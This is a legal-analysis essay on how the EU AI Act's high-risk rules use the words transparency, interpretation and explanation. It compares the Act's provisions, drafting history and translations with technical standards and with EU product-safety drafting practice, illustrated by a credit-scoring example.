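# Transparency, explainability and interpretability in the EU AI Act: what product-safety and financial law suggest for drafting its high-risk duties

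## What the three words mean and how the laws compared here work

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, regulates most AI systems very little, and puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, which either form part of certain regulated products or have certain listed uses, such as scoring people for credit. High-risk systems must be transparent, their users must be able to interpret the output, and some people can ask for an explanation of a decision that a system helped to make. No article of the Act defines transparency, interpretation or explanation. Laws on medical devices, machinery, consumer credit and securities have imposed comparable duties for decades, mostly by specifying a document, who receives it and a test of whether it is good enough.

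Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank runs her details through a scoring system bought from a software company, the system returns a score of 512, and a loan officer turns her down. A demand that the bank "be transparent" could then mean at least four things.

A disclosure duty requires someone to provide specified information about a product or system in general, whether or not a particular decision is in question. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system could meet such a duty by giving every applicant the same leaflet on the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how often it is wrong. The leaflet would not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. A law that entitles her to the reasons in her own case, such as two missed payments last year and a credit card near its limit, imposes an explanation duty.

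A score of 512 means little to the loan officer unless she knows the scale, the usual size of the error, and that the company tuned the system on salaried borrowers and it does badly with the self-employed. An interpretation duty requires the company to design the system so that the officer can read the score correctly and act on it properly, and the company can breach that duty even after publishing everything it knows.

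A supervisor who suspects that the system marks down applicants from certain postcodes will want test results, logs, the design file and perhaps the source code, with a right to see them even if the company objects. An inspection duty is a duty to keep such material and open it to an authority or assessor who checks it independently. The material might run to thousands of pages and would be useless to the applicant, while the supervisor could learn almost nothing about postcodes from the two reasons the applicant was given.

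### Technical definitions

One possible source for the missing definitions is *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system reached a decision, and interpretability to why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. Transparency in this sense extends to the training data, the structure of the model, and who decided to deploy the system and when. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair. NIST is revising the guide, so the wording may change.

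ISO and IEC, the international bodies that jointly write AI standards, group the three terms differently. Their general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), has headings for explainability and transparency but not for interpretability. A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), covers only explainability and interpretability. In its introduction, the two bodies acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term, so that firms can use the document to meet legal requirements "labelled one way or another".

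In the 2022 vocabulary, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to the relevant stakeholders. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC changed "made available" to "communicated", a small edit that would matter a good deal in a statute. A bank that posts its leaflet on a web page nobody visits has made the information available, but it would struggle to argue that it has communicated it. A separate standard, numbered 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sorts the information into a taxonomy. The headings in its European edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) include intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses and performance measures, and could almost serve as the leaflet's table of contents.

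Researchers do not agree on the terms either. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, found no clear consensus on any of the three and noted that writers sometimes use them interchangeably. Schnurr quotes a survey by Arrieta and colleagues that calls a model transparent if it is understandable "by itself". By that definition, no leaflet could make a system transparent. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, saw the same lack of consensus among standards writers. They themselves treat explainability as a capacity to communicate and interpretability as a capacity of the human mind.

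In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act itself uses the three words interchangeably, and that the resulting liability risk would deter investment. They want the law to draw explicit boundaries between the terms, and propose definitions that treat transparency as the larger idea and the other two as its components. But their definitions change within a few pages. They define interpretability at one point as an AI system's capacity to model cause and effect in a form that people readily understand, and later as the extent to which experts in a field can understand an algorithm's outputs.

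| Word | NIST | ISO/IEC | Teodorescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it | Appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders | How far people without a technical background can get at and understand the system's inner workings |
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | The system can give reasons for its outputs that people, or at least experts in the field, understand |
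| Interpretability | What the output means, given the purpose of the system | Falls under the umbrella term "explainability" | How far experts in the field can understand the outputs, given the complexity of the model |

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. Under the NIST scheme, that is a question of interpretability, and NIST advises managing interpretability risks by describing why a system made a particular prediction. Under TS 6254 it is a question of explainability, and the technology trade association ITI (2022) also uses that word for "why" questions. If a clause required "explainability" and left its meaning to technical usage, her rights would depend on which document the judge relied on.

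A distinction between two kinds of method has held steadier than the vocabulary. Some models are intrinsically interpretable, meaning that a person can read the decision rule off the model itself. Schnurr gives decision trees and logistic regression as examples. Lenders have long used logistic regression for credit scoring, and in its simplest form it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

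Here p is the estimated probability that the borrower will default, each x is a fact about the borrower, and each b is the weight of that fact in the model. If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default (e to the power 0.7 is about 2.0), regardless of the other facts in the application. The loan officer can see this without any further tool. Access to a model's parameters does not by itself make the model understandable, though. ISO/IEC noted in its March 2025 draft of TS 6254 that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. Schnurr makes the same point about large language models, arguing that a human reader learns almost nothing from their numerical values even though those values specify the models completely.

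For models like those, engineers use post-hoc explanations, built by analysing the model after training. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, and a local one deals with a single output. A counterfactual, a popular type of local explanation, describes a change that would have led to a different result, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model itself, it can be wrong about how the model works. Nannini and colleagues list fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, among the field's open problems.

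Even an accurate statement may not answer the applicant's question. The draft of TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected a decision, from a justification, which identifies information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose the applicant's income was low enough to justify refusal, but the model's decision was based on her missed payments. "Your income was too low" would be a justification but not a rationale. The draft accepts either as the basis of an explanation. A law that grants "an explanation" without specifying which kind may do the same, and the applicant could then spend a year raising her income when her missed payments were the reason for the refusal.

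Schnurr argues against requiring intrinsically interpretable models everywhere because they regularly predict less accurately than complex ones. Such a requirement would be simpler, but Schnurr would leave the choice to guidance for each area of risk.

### The AI Act's roles, categories and dates

Most of the Act's duties fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that built its own scoring system would be both. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone whom a deployer makes a decision about with the help of an AI system.

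The provider must ensure that a high-risk system meets the technical requirements. The deployer, as Schnurr describes the role, mainly has to use the system properly, which means following the provider's instructions, arranging human oversight, keeping the logs under its control and reporting problems back. A bank that puts its own name on a high-risk system it bought, or substantially modifies it, can become a provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

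An AI system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product legislation, such as the laws on medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by that legislation, or a safety component of one, and the legislation requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists uses, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and the assessment of a person's creditworthiness, which covers the loan applicant's case.

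The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The maker of the scoring system in the example therefore does not have to meet the technical requirements before December 2027.

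### Product-safety law and statutory definitions

EU product-safety law separates the goal from the means. The legislature writes essential requirements in general terms, such as that a product must be safe in normal use and come with instructions its users can understand. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, which supply the measurements and test methods. These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to it meets the requirements it covers. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements, and for riskier products an independent body takes part. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can test samples, demand the technical documentation (the file that shows how the product complies) and order a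 product off the market. Schnurr notes that the AI Act follows this model, which partly explains its vagueness. An essential requirement can use a word like "transparent" on the assumption that a standard will supply the detail. Credit and securities law rely less on standards, and the legislature or regulator more often prescribes what the required documents must contain.

A statutory definition fixes what a word means throughout the law that contains it, and courts apply that meaning even where ordinary speech differs. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" in this way. Where EU legislation leaves a word undefined, the Court of Justice of the European Union considers its usual meaning in everyday language, its context and the purpose of the surrounding rules. In *easyCar* (2005), the Court held that car hire was a "transport service", a phrase that the directive on distance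 selling did not define. People who hired cars online therefore did not have the right of withdrawal that the directive gave to most other distance buyers. Technical usage may inform the Court's interpretation, but neither NIST's guide nor an ISO/IEC vocabulary binds it. A definition also creates no obligation by itself. Even if the Act defined "explanation", the loan applicant would still need an article requiring the bank to give her one by a set deadline.

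## Where the AI Act says transparent, interpret and explain

Article 3 of the AI Act defines about seventy terms, including "instructions for use", the information a provider supplies to inform the deployer about matters such as a system's intended purpose and proper use. It does not define transparency, interpretation or explanation, and the 2026 amendment did not change that. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment added definitions for two sizes of company and lengthened the definition of "safety component". Readers therefore have to work out what the three undefined words mean from how the legislature used them.

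### The provisions

The table covers the main places where the words appear, along with Article 50, which has "transparency" in its title. The wording of Article 13 comes from *Article 13*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. That edition reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and marks no change to the article. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, guide interpretation but impose no duties.

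| Provision | Key words | Who owes what to whom | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | Transparency "means" development and use that allow "appropriate traceability and explainability" | No one in particular; it mentions deployers, affected persons and people who interact with a system | None of its own; touches on disclosure, explanation and inspection |
| Recital 72 | "understand how the AI system works" | Provider to deployer: a suitable design, with instructions | None of its own; background to Article 13 |
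| Article 13(1) | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Provider to deployer: the design of the system | Interpretation |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | "information that is relevant to explain its output" | Provider to deployer: a description of what the system can do, in the instructions for use | Disclosure |
| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | "information to enable deployers to interpret the output" | Provider to deployer: guidance in the instructions for use | Disclosure, in support of interpretation |
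| Article 13(3)(d) | "facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" | Provider to deployer: a description of technical measures, in the instructions for use | Disclosure, in support of interpretation |
| Article 14(4)(c) | "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" | Provider to the people who oversee the system: a system they can read | Interpretation |
| Article 50 | "Transparency obligations" in the title; mostly "inform" and "disclose" in the text | Provider or deployer to people who meet a system or its output: notice that AI is involved | Disclosure |
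| Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Deployer to affected person: an account of a particular decision | Explanation |

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that gives an applicant a score of 512. Under Article 13(1), the software company must design the system so that the bank can interpret the score correctly and use it appropriately. Articles 13(3)(b)(vii) and 13(3)(d) also mention interpretation, but they list what the instructions for use must contain. The company could comply with point (vii) by clearly explaining the scale and its usual error in the instructions, but still breach Article 13(1) if the loan officer's screen showed only "high" or "low" and she could not tell how close the applicant was to the line between them.

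Point (iv) contains the word "explain", but it only requires the instructions to describe any feature that explains the system's output, such as a list of the factors that lowered a score. It does not require anyone to be given an explanation. The obligation applies only "where applicable", and *Towards transparent AI* (Moreira, Freitas and Novais) asks what that qualification covers. It might mean "where technically possible", or "where the field of use or some other law requires it". On the first reading, a company could build a system that cannot explain its scores and then omit this entry from the instructions.

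Article 13 names the deployer, which is usually an organisation such as a bank, but the person who reads the score is an officer who works there. Schnurr infers from the references to interpretation that the article must be meant to help people acting on the deployer's behalf, although it never mentions them. Article 14(4)(c) explicitly refers to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns oversight. The gap matters in hospitals too. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) studied a system that helps intensive-care coordinators choose which patients can move to another ward. They found that the Act puts its obligations on the provider and the deployer, and hardly addresses the needs of the clinician who reads the prediction.

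Article 50 covers chatbots, synthetic images and text, emotion recognition and a few other cases, whether or not the system is high-risk. If the bank's website had a chatbot that took loan applications, the applicant would have to be told that she was dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious, but she would not have to be told anything about her score. Article 26(11), which uses only the word "inform", also requires the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about her. Only Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, and Schnurr takes this to mean an explanation of the system's role in the decision, not of the reasons for its output.

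None of the articles in the table creates an inspection duty. The Act uses different terms for inspection, such as technical documentation, logs and access, mainly in Articles 11 and 12 and the provisions on market surveillance. The closest link between transparency and inspection is the second sentence of Article 13(1), which requires a type and degree of transparency that helps the provider and deployer meet their other obligations, including keeping records and cooperating with authorities.

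The word a provision uses is a poor guide to the duty it imposes, so it is safer to check who receives what. "Interpret" appears in both design duties and disclosure duties, "explain" appears in a disclosure duty and in the right to an explanation, and "transparency" appears in the titles of two articles with different recipients.

### How the wording changed

Part of this untidiness predates the Act. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, which recital 27 summarises. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), the group treated explainability as a component of transparency, but also had a principle of "explicability", which it connected with fair procedure. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI barely mentioned explainability.

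The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Article 13(1) of the proposal was close to the final text, but had "users" instead of "deployers". The word "explain" did not appear in Article 13, and the proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation. In recital 47, the Commission gave the opacity of some systems as its reason for requiring a "certain degree" of transparency.

The right to an explanation came from the European Parliament. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* traces it to a September 2022 opinion of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The committee also wanted a new Article 4a to define transparency. The Council, which represents member state governments, did not include the right in its own position later that year.

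In June 2023 Parliament adopted amendments that defined transparency twice. The proposed Article 4a, which set out general principles for all AI systems, defined it as developing and using systems in a way that allowed appropriate traceability and explainability, made people aware that they were dealing with AI, and informed them about the system's limits and their rights. Parliament's version of Article 13(1), which covered high-risk systems, defined it as using all technical means available under the state of the art, when the system went on the market, to make its output interpretable by the provider and the user.

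Under Parliament's Article 13(1), a user who could interpret the output and knew in general how the system worked would thereby be able to explain its decisions to the affected person. A new Article 68c, which referred back to Article 13(1), gave that person the right to the explanation. In the loan example, the company would have had to make the score interpretable to the bank so that the bank could explain the refusal to the applicant.

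Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023, and most of this structure disappeared from the articles:

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| General definition of transparency | Article 4a | Recital 27 |
| Definition of transparency for high-risk systems | Output made interpretable by all available technical means | None; operation must be "sufficiently transparent" |
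| "Explain" in the instructions for use | The degree to which the system can provide an explanation for its decisions | Capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining the output, "where applicable" |
| Content of the explanation to an affected person | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
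| Link between the explanation and Article 13(1) | Express cross-reference | None |

The negotiators also softened the text on human oversight. The 2021 proposal required overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final Article 14(4)(a) requires them to be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) had objected in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that it was surely impossible to fully understand a black-box model.

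A provider could argue in court that Article 13(1) does not require the best explanation method on the market, since Parliament proposed a duty to use every available technical means and the legislature adopted a weaker one. This history would give the argument only modest support, because negotiators drop wording for many reasons and the final text gives no reason for the change. The history also weakens any claim by a provider that interpretation is optional, because the word stayed in Article 13(1) from the first proposal to the last.

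### Whether the Act confuses the words

Teodorescu and colleagues, who complain that the terms are used interchangeably, quote the draft wording of Article 13(1), which has "users" where the Act now has "deployers". Their complaint therefore needs checking against the current text.

In most of the articles, the system's operation is transparent, the deployer or overseer interprets the output, and the deployer explains a decision to the person it affects. Exchanging these words would change or obscure the duties. If Article 13(1) required systems to be "sufficiently interpretable to enable deployers to explain" their output, the bank would have to be able to give reasons to someone else. If Article 86 gave the applicant a right to "interpret" the decision, it would be unclear what the bank owed her.

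Point (iv) of the list in Article 13(3)(b) fits less neatly. It refers to explaining the output, with no mention of who explains it or to whom, while point (vii) refers to interpreting the output. Point (iv) can be read as covering features of the system, and point (vii) as covering guidance on reading the result. But a provider who treated them as one entry and wrote a single paragraph for both would not be obviously wrong.

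The recitals are less consistent. Recital 27's definition of transparency includes explainability but does not mention interpretation. Recital 59, on law enforcement, warns about systems that are not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented", where "explainable" would be redundant if transparency already included it. Some readers nonetheless take recital 27 as the Act's definition. For example, *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) bases its transparency requirements partly on "the definition provided by the AI Act" and also requires openness to all stakeholders, which goes well beyond Article 13.

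The criticism that the Act uses these terms interchangeably therefore applies somewhat to the recitals but little to the articles. The Act does not define the terms, but it treats transparency as the means of enabling deployers to interpret a system's output correctly.

Gyevnar and colleagues reached a similar view from the 2021 proposal. They argued that transparency in the law is a means to wider ends, such as accountability and the protection of rights, while explainable AI researchers tend to treat it as an end in itself and as a property of the algorithm. But they still wanted the legislature to define transparency, interpretability and explainability, because engineers could not otherwise tell what to build.

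Schnurr, working from the final text, also treats transparency as a route to interpretation. He distinguishes a broad sense of interpretation, understanding how the system works in general, from a narrow one, understanding why it produced a certain output. He thinks information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the requirement to make output interpretable. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), a catalogue of the risks behind Articles 9 to 15, supports separating transparency, as the means, from interpretation, as the end. It lists lack of transparency during operation and output that lacks interpretability as separate entries, and traces the second to Articles 13(1), 13(3)(b)(vii) and 14(4)(c).

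Bordt and colleagues saw the draft as more open, and thought explainability could be read either as a free-standing obligation or as one part of transparency. They leaned towards the view that high-risk systems had to be interpretable but did not have to come with explanations in the computer scientist's sense, and they asked the legislature to settle the point. The legislature did so only in part. Article 86 of the final Act creates a free-standing right to an explanation, but that right binds the deployer, and what Article 13 requires of providers is nearly as open as before.

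Pavlidis (2024) wrote *Unlocking the Black Box* after the political deal on the Act but before its official publication. He called explainability one of the Act's fundamental principles and said that its content was still to be determined. He distinguished it from transparency because making information available does not make it comprehensible. The distinction is sound, but the Act uses the words differently. Article 13(2) requires instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", so a provider's transparency duty already includes comprehensibility. Nannini, who worked from the final text, focused less on the labels than on the missing detail, finding no clear standard for a sufficient explanation and no method for judging whether one had worked.

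The dispute affects what a provider has to build. Suppose the company's scoring model is a neural network. If Article 13 contained a free-standing explainability duty, the company might need a tool that gives reasons for each score, or might have to switch to a simpler model. Bordt and colleagues noted that if the law required input data to be entirely traceable, black-box systems could not be used for high-risk purposes. If Article 13 requires transparency only as a means to interpretation, the company can choose its method, and good documentation may be enough.

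Panigutti and colleagues, in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023), tested the second possibility on the draft, using a system that monitors students during online exams. According to Nannini, they showed that documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures could meet the transparency and oversight requirements without an explanation technique or an intrinsically interpretable model. Gabriele Mazzini, a co-author, had led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, which gives this reading some weight. But exam monitoring is a favourable case for it. An invigilator can usually check a flag by watching the recording, whereas a loan officer cannot check whether an applicant will default, so she depends much more on the information the system provides about its score.

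Even on the ordered reading, the Act does not specify how much transparency is "sufficient". Gyevnar and colleagues pointed out that the draft required an appropriate degree of transparency without distinguishing between applications, and the final text has the same gap. They also noted that the draft did not define "output". Explanation tools distinguish external outputs, such as a classification, from internal ones, such as the weights a model gives to different facts. Article 3 now defines "input data" but still does not define "output". The company has to help the officer interpret only the number 512 if that is the whole output, but also part of the model if the output includes the weight on missed payments.

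Much of the confusion critics find in the Act is in the commentary on it. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) described Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) of the proposal as "explainability obligations", although those provisions used the words "transparent" and "interpret". Gyevnar and colleagues similarly called the instructions for use an explainability requirement. Moreira and colleagues searched the final Act for all three word stems, then listed Article 14(4) under obligations to explain.

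Compliance tools do the same. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking systems against the Act's requirements, groups explainability, traceability, disclosure and interpretability under Article 13. Under that article it also includes a check that users know they are dealing with an AI system, which Article 50 covers. It extends Article 13 to regulators and auditors, whom the article does not mention. A company that followed the framework would probably do more than Article 13 requires but would have trouble telling which checks were legally necessary.

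Buttaboni and Floridi (2026), as summarised by Hummel and colleagues, try to supply the missing structure with a regulatory taxonomy in which transparency, traceability, interpretability and explainability are separate but interdependent layers. Hummel and colleagues observe that the Act uses "transparency" broadly enough to cover technical documentation, system capabilities and the information a deployer needs to interpret output. The Act can use the term this broadly and still be orderly, provided each article makes clear which part of transparency it covers.

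### The German and French texts

All official language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic, and the Court of Justice compares them when the wording of one is unclear. If the legislature had treated the three words as synonyms, one might expect the translations to use their equivalents interchangeably.

| English | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| "transparent", Article 13(1) | *transparent* | *transparent* |
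| "interpret", Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) | *interpretieren* | *interpréter* |
| "explain", Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | *Erläuterung* | *expliquer* |
| "explanations", Article 86 | *Erläuterung* | *explications* |
| "explainability", recital 27 | *erklärbar* | *explicabilité* |

Neither version merges interpretation with explanation. The German text also makes a distinction that the English and French lack. In recital 27, systems must be *erklärbar* ("explainable"), the usual root of the German term for "explainable AI". Under Article 86, the applicant receives an *Erläuterung*, which is closer to a clarification that one person gives another. A German lawyer would therefore have less reason than an English one to assume that the right in Article 86 depends on the technical property in recital 27. The comparison is only mild evidence of what the legislature intended, because translators working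 from an English draft tend to keep its distinctions whether or not the drafters considered them important.

The French and German versions do help with a small ambiguity in Article 13(1). Deployers must be able to interpret a system's output "and use it appropriately", and in English "it" could mean the system or the output. The French *les utiliser* is plural and can only refer to the outputs (*les sorties*), and in the German the outputs are also the object of both verbs. The bank must therefore be able to use the 512 itself appropriately, and general competence in operating the software would not be enough.

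### Guidance and practice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July 2026, cover only Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Their general title could easily mislead a company looking for official help with transparency. The maker of the credit-scoring system would find guidance there on telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, but not on making a score interpretable.

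The narrow scope follows from the Act. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) cites Article 96(1)(d) as the legal basis, which covers guidelines on Article 50 alone. Guidance on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on transparency and oversight for high-risk systems, comes under a different point of Article 96. The Commission had good reason to deal with Article 50 first, since its obligations were about to apply and the high-risk rules had just been postponed. But the Commission now uses the phrase "transparency obligations" for the part of the Act that has least to do with interpreting output.

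Without more detail in the Act, people who turn it into working documents tend to repeat its wording. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance checklist for employers' use of language models. One item is whether the design is transparent enough for deployers to make sense of the output and use the system properly. This is almost the wording of Article 13(1), and it gives a recruiter about as much reason to tick the box as to leave it blank.

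*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight practitioners, out of 50 people approached, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025. The participants were a university researcher with legal expertise, consultants in regulation and AI governance, a data engineer, a sales executive, the head of an AI company and two research scientists. They tended to agree that there was no settled definition rather than argue for rival ones. One said that "every stakeholder understands explainability differently", and another that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several expected companies to respond with superficial explanations meant to satisfy the rules and of little use to anyone.

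Eight volunteers are too few to show how common these views are, and only some of them worked mainly on legal or compliance questions. The interview guide may also have added to the uncertainty. Its background note described Article 13 as requiring outputs that are "explainable to relevant stakeholders", but the article requires output that deployers can interpret. The participants were therefore answering questions about an obligation that the Act does not contain in that form.

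## How product-safety law writes an information duty

The EU institutions have drafting rules meant to prevent the kind of uncertainty those practitioners described. The legal services of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission set them out in the *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), for anyone who drafts EU legislation. The European Parliament's *Joint Handbook*, a collection of standard wording for legislative acts, includes the guide as an annex. The guide is not binding, so an article that ignores it is still valid law.

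### The EU's drafting rules

Drafters should use the same term for the same concept throughout an act, avoiding synonyms even if the style suffers somewhat, and never use one term for two concepts. The rule extends to related acts in the same field, so it matters to anyone who wants to bring a definition into the AI Act from another law. If a word has several meanings and the act intends only one, drafters should define it in a single article of definitions near the beginning. The AI Act uses "transparency" in different ways, so the term should be defined there.

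A definition should not contain a rule. The guide's example of bad drafting comes from a text on ship safety, where the definition of "complaint" also prohibits revealing the complainant's identity to the ship's master or owner. A reader looking for a duty of confidentiality could easily miss it there.

Recitals should not contain rules either, because their purpose is to give reasons for the articles. The definition of transparency in recital 27 of the AI Act is therefore in the wrong place, which affects how a court can use it.

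The European Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989) that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but cannot itself be a rule. The case concerned EU aid for storing beef. The general rule allowed aid only for meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days before storage, though several temporary regulations had extended the limit to ten days. Casa, a German meat company, stored some beef after the six days under a later regulation. The German text of that regulation had a recital about the need to adapt the time limit, but none of its articles changed the limit. The German authorities wanted part of the money back, and the Court held that the six-day limit applied. The recital's absence from every other language version also weakened Casa's case. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court said more directly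 that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to depart from an act's actual provisions.

A judge could therefore use recital 27 to help choose between two readings of "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13(1). But if a software company sold a bank a scoring system that fell short of the "explainability" in the recital, the bank would still have to show that the company had breached an article.

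The guide also warns against leaving wording vague in order to get a deal. The Court may read an unclear provision restrictively, contrary to what the negotiators wanted. The AI Act requires instructions to describe features relevant to explaining the output "where applicable". That phrase may be an example of such vague wording, in which case a restrictive reading could leave those who wanted more explanation with less.

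For regulations, which bind companies directly, the guide offers the model opening "Every company shall keep a register". This wording identifies who must act and something an inspector can ask to see.

### The model provisions of 2008

EU product-safety law bases most of its information duties on a template, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which is a set of model articles with blanks for the details of each product. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) credits the template with keeping product laws consistent. According to Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025), 30 EU acts follow it. It cannot bind later legislatures, which may depart from it where a sector needs something different, but Parliament and the Council called it "a clear political commitment". In a reply to the European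 Parliament (2026), the Commission said it expected to propose revising the template in the third quarter of 2026, as part of a single European Product Act.

The problem in 2008 was much like the AI Act's today. Older product laws had used some terms without defining them, so guidelines were needed to explain them, and the definitions the laws did contain did not always match. The European Parliament and Council responded with 17 model definitions. They cover people, such as the manufacturer and the importer, and events, such as a recall or the first sale of a product in the EU. They also cover things such as the CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to indicate that a product meets EU requirements. None defines a quality such as "safe", "clear" or "transparent".

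The manufacturer's main information duties follow the same approach:

| Model provision | What the manufacturer must provide or keep | For whom | When | Quality required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2(2), (3) and (9) | Technical documentation | National authorities, on a reasoned request | Drawn up before sale and kept for a period that each law sets | Enough to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority easily understands |
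| R2(6) | Name and contact address | No one in particular | When the product goes on the market | On the product itself, if there is room |
| R2(7) | Instructions and safety information | Consumers and other end-users | With the product | In an easily understood language, as the Member State determines |
| R2(2) and R10 | Declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product meets the requirements | No one in particular; importers keep a copy for the authorities | Once the assessment has shown compliance, with continuous updates | Follows a model in the Decision's annex |
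| R12 | CE marking | No one in particular | Before the product goes on the market | Visible, legible and indelible |

Each quality in the last column describes a particular document or mark. "Legible" describes the CE marking, and "easily understood" describes the language of the instructions. A kettle manufacturer has to put a booklet in the box, which an inspector can check by opening it, but never has to decide whether the kettle itself is transparent. EU medical device law also defines the terms "label" and "instructions for use".

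The kinds of duty also differ in who receives the information. Disclosure gives buyers the instructions, and inspection lets the authority demand the technical documentation, which buyers have no right to see under the model provisions. Article R2 has nothing like an explanation duty, because a manufacturer does not normally make decisions about its customers. The template is therefore of little help with Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to an explanation.

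### Six drafting questions

These provisions suggest six questions to settle when drafting an information duty: who owes it, to whom, about what, when, in what form, and how an authority judges compliance. The model provisions leave some of these open. Article R2(7), for example, describes the content only as "instructions and safety information", because the drafters of a law on a particular product, such as lifts or toys, know better what its users need to be told.

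Toys are a convenient example because they are on the AI Act's Annex I list, so an AI toy can be a high-risk system, whereas the 2026 amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct regime. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, will apply in full from 1 August 2030, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025). Article 6 of the regulation requires warnings where a toy needs them for safe use. Suppose a company sells a garden swing that can hold a child of up to 50 kilograms. The table compares the company's duty to warn buyers with the first sentence of Article 13(1) of the AI Act.

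| Question | Toy warnings, Articles 6 and 7(8) | AI Act, Article 13(1), first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | The manufacturer | Not stated; Article 16 makes the provider responsible |
| To whom? | The consumer | Deployers |
| About what? | The minimum age and, where appropriate, the user's abilities, weight limits and adult supervision | The system's "operation", with no list |
| When? | Before purchase, including in online sales | During design and development |
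| In what form? | On the toy, a label or the packaging, in a language the Member State determines | Not stated |
| How is it judged? | By visibility and legibility criteria in an annex | By whether the operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately |

The swing manufacturer can use this almost as a checklist. Even the requirement to be "legible" has a measurable minimum. Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 published* gives the minimum x-height, the height of a lower-case x, as 1.2 millimetres for most toys and 0.9 millimetres for those whose packaging has no surface of 80 square centimetres or more. An inspector could therefore settle a dispute about letter size by measuring it. The regulation also fills in blanks in the 2008 template. For example, it requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation for ten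 years.

The company still has to judge whether the swing needs a warning about adult supervision, and no physical measurement can show whether a parent understood it. But any disagreement would be about a specific sentence on the box.

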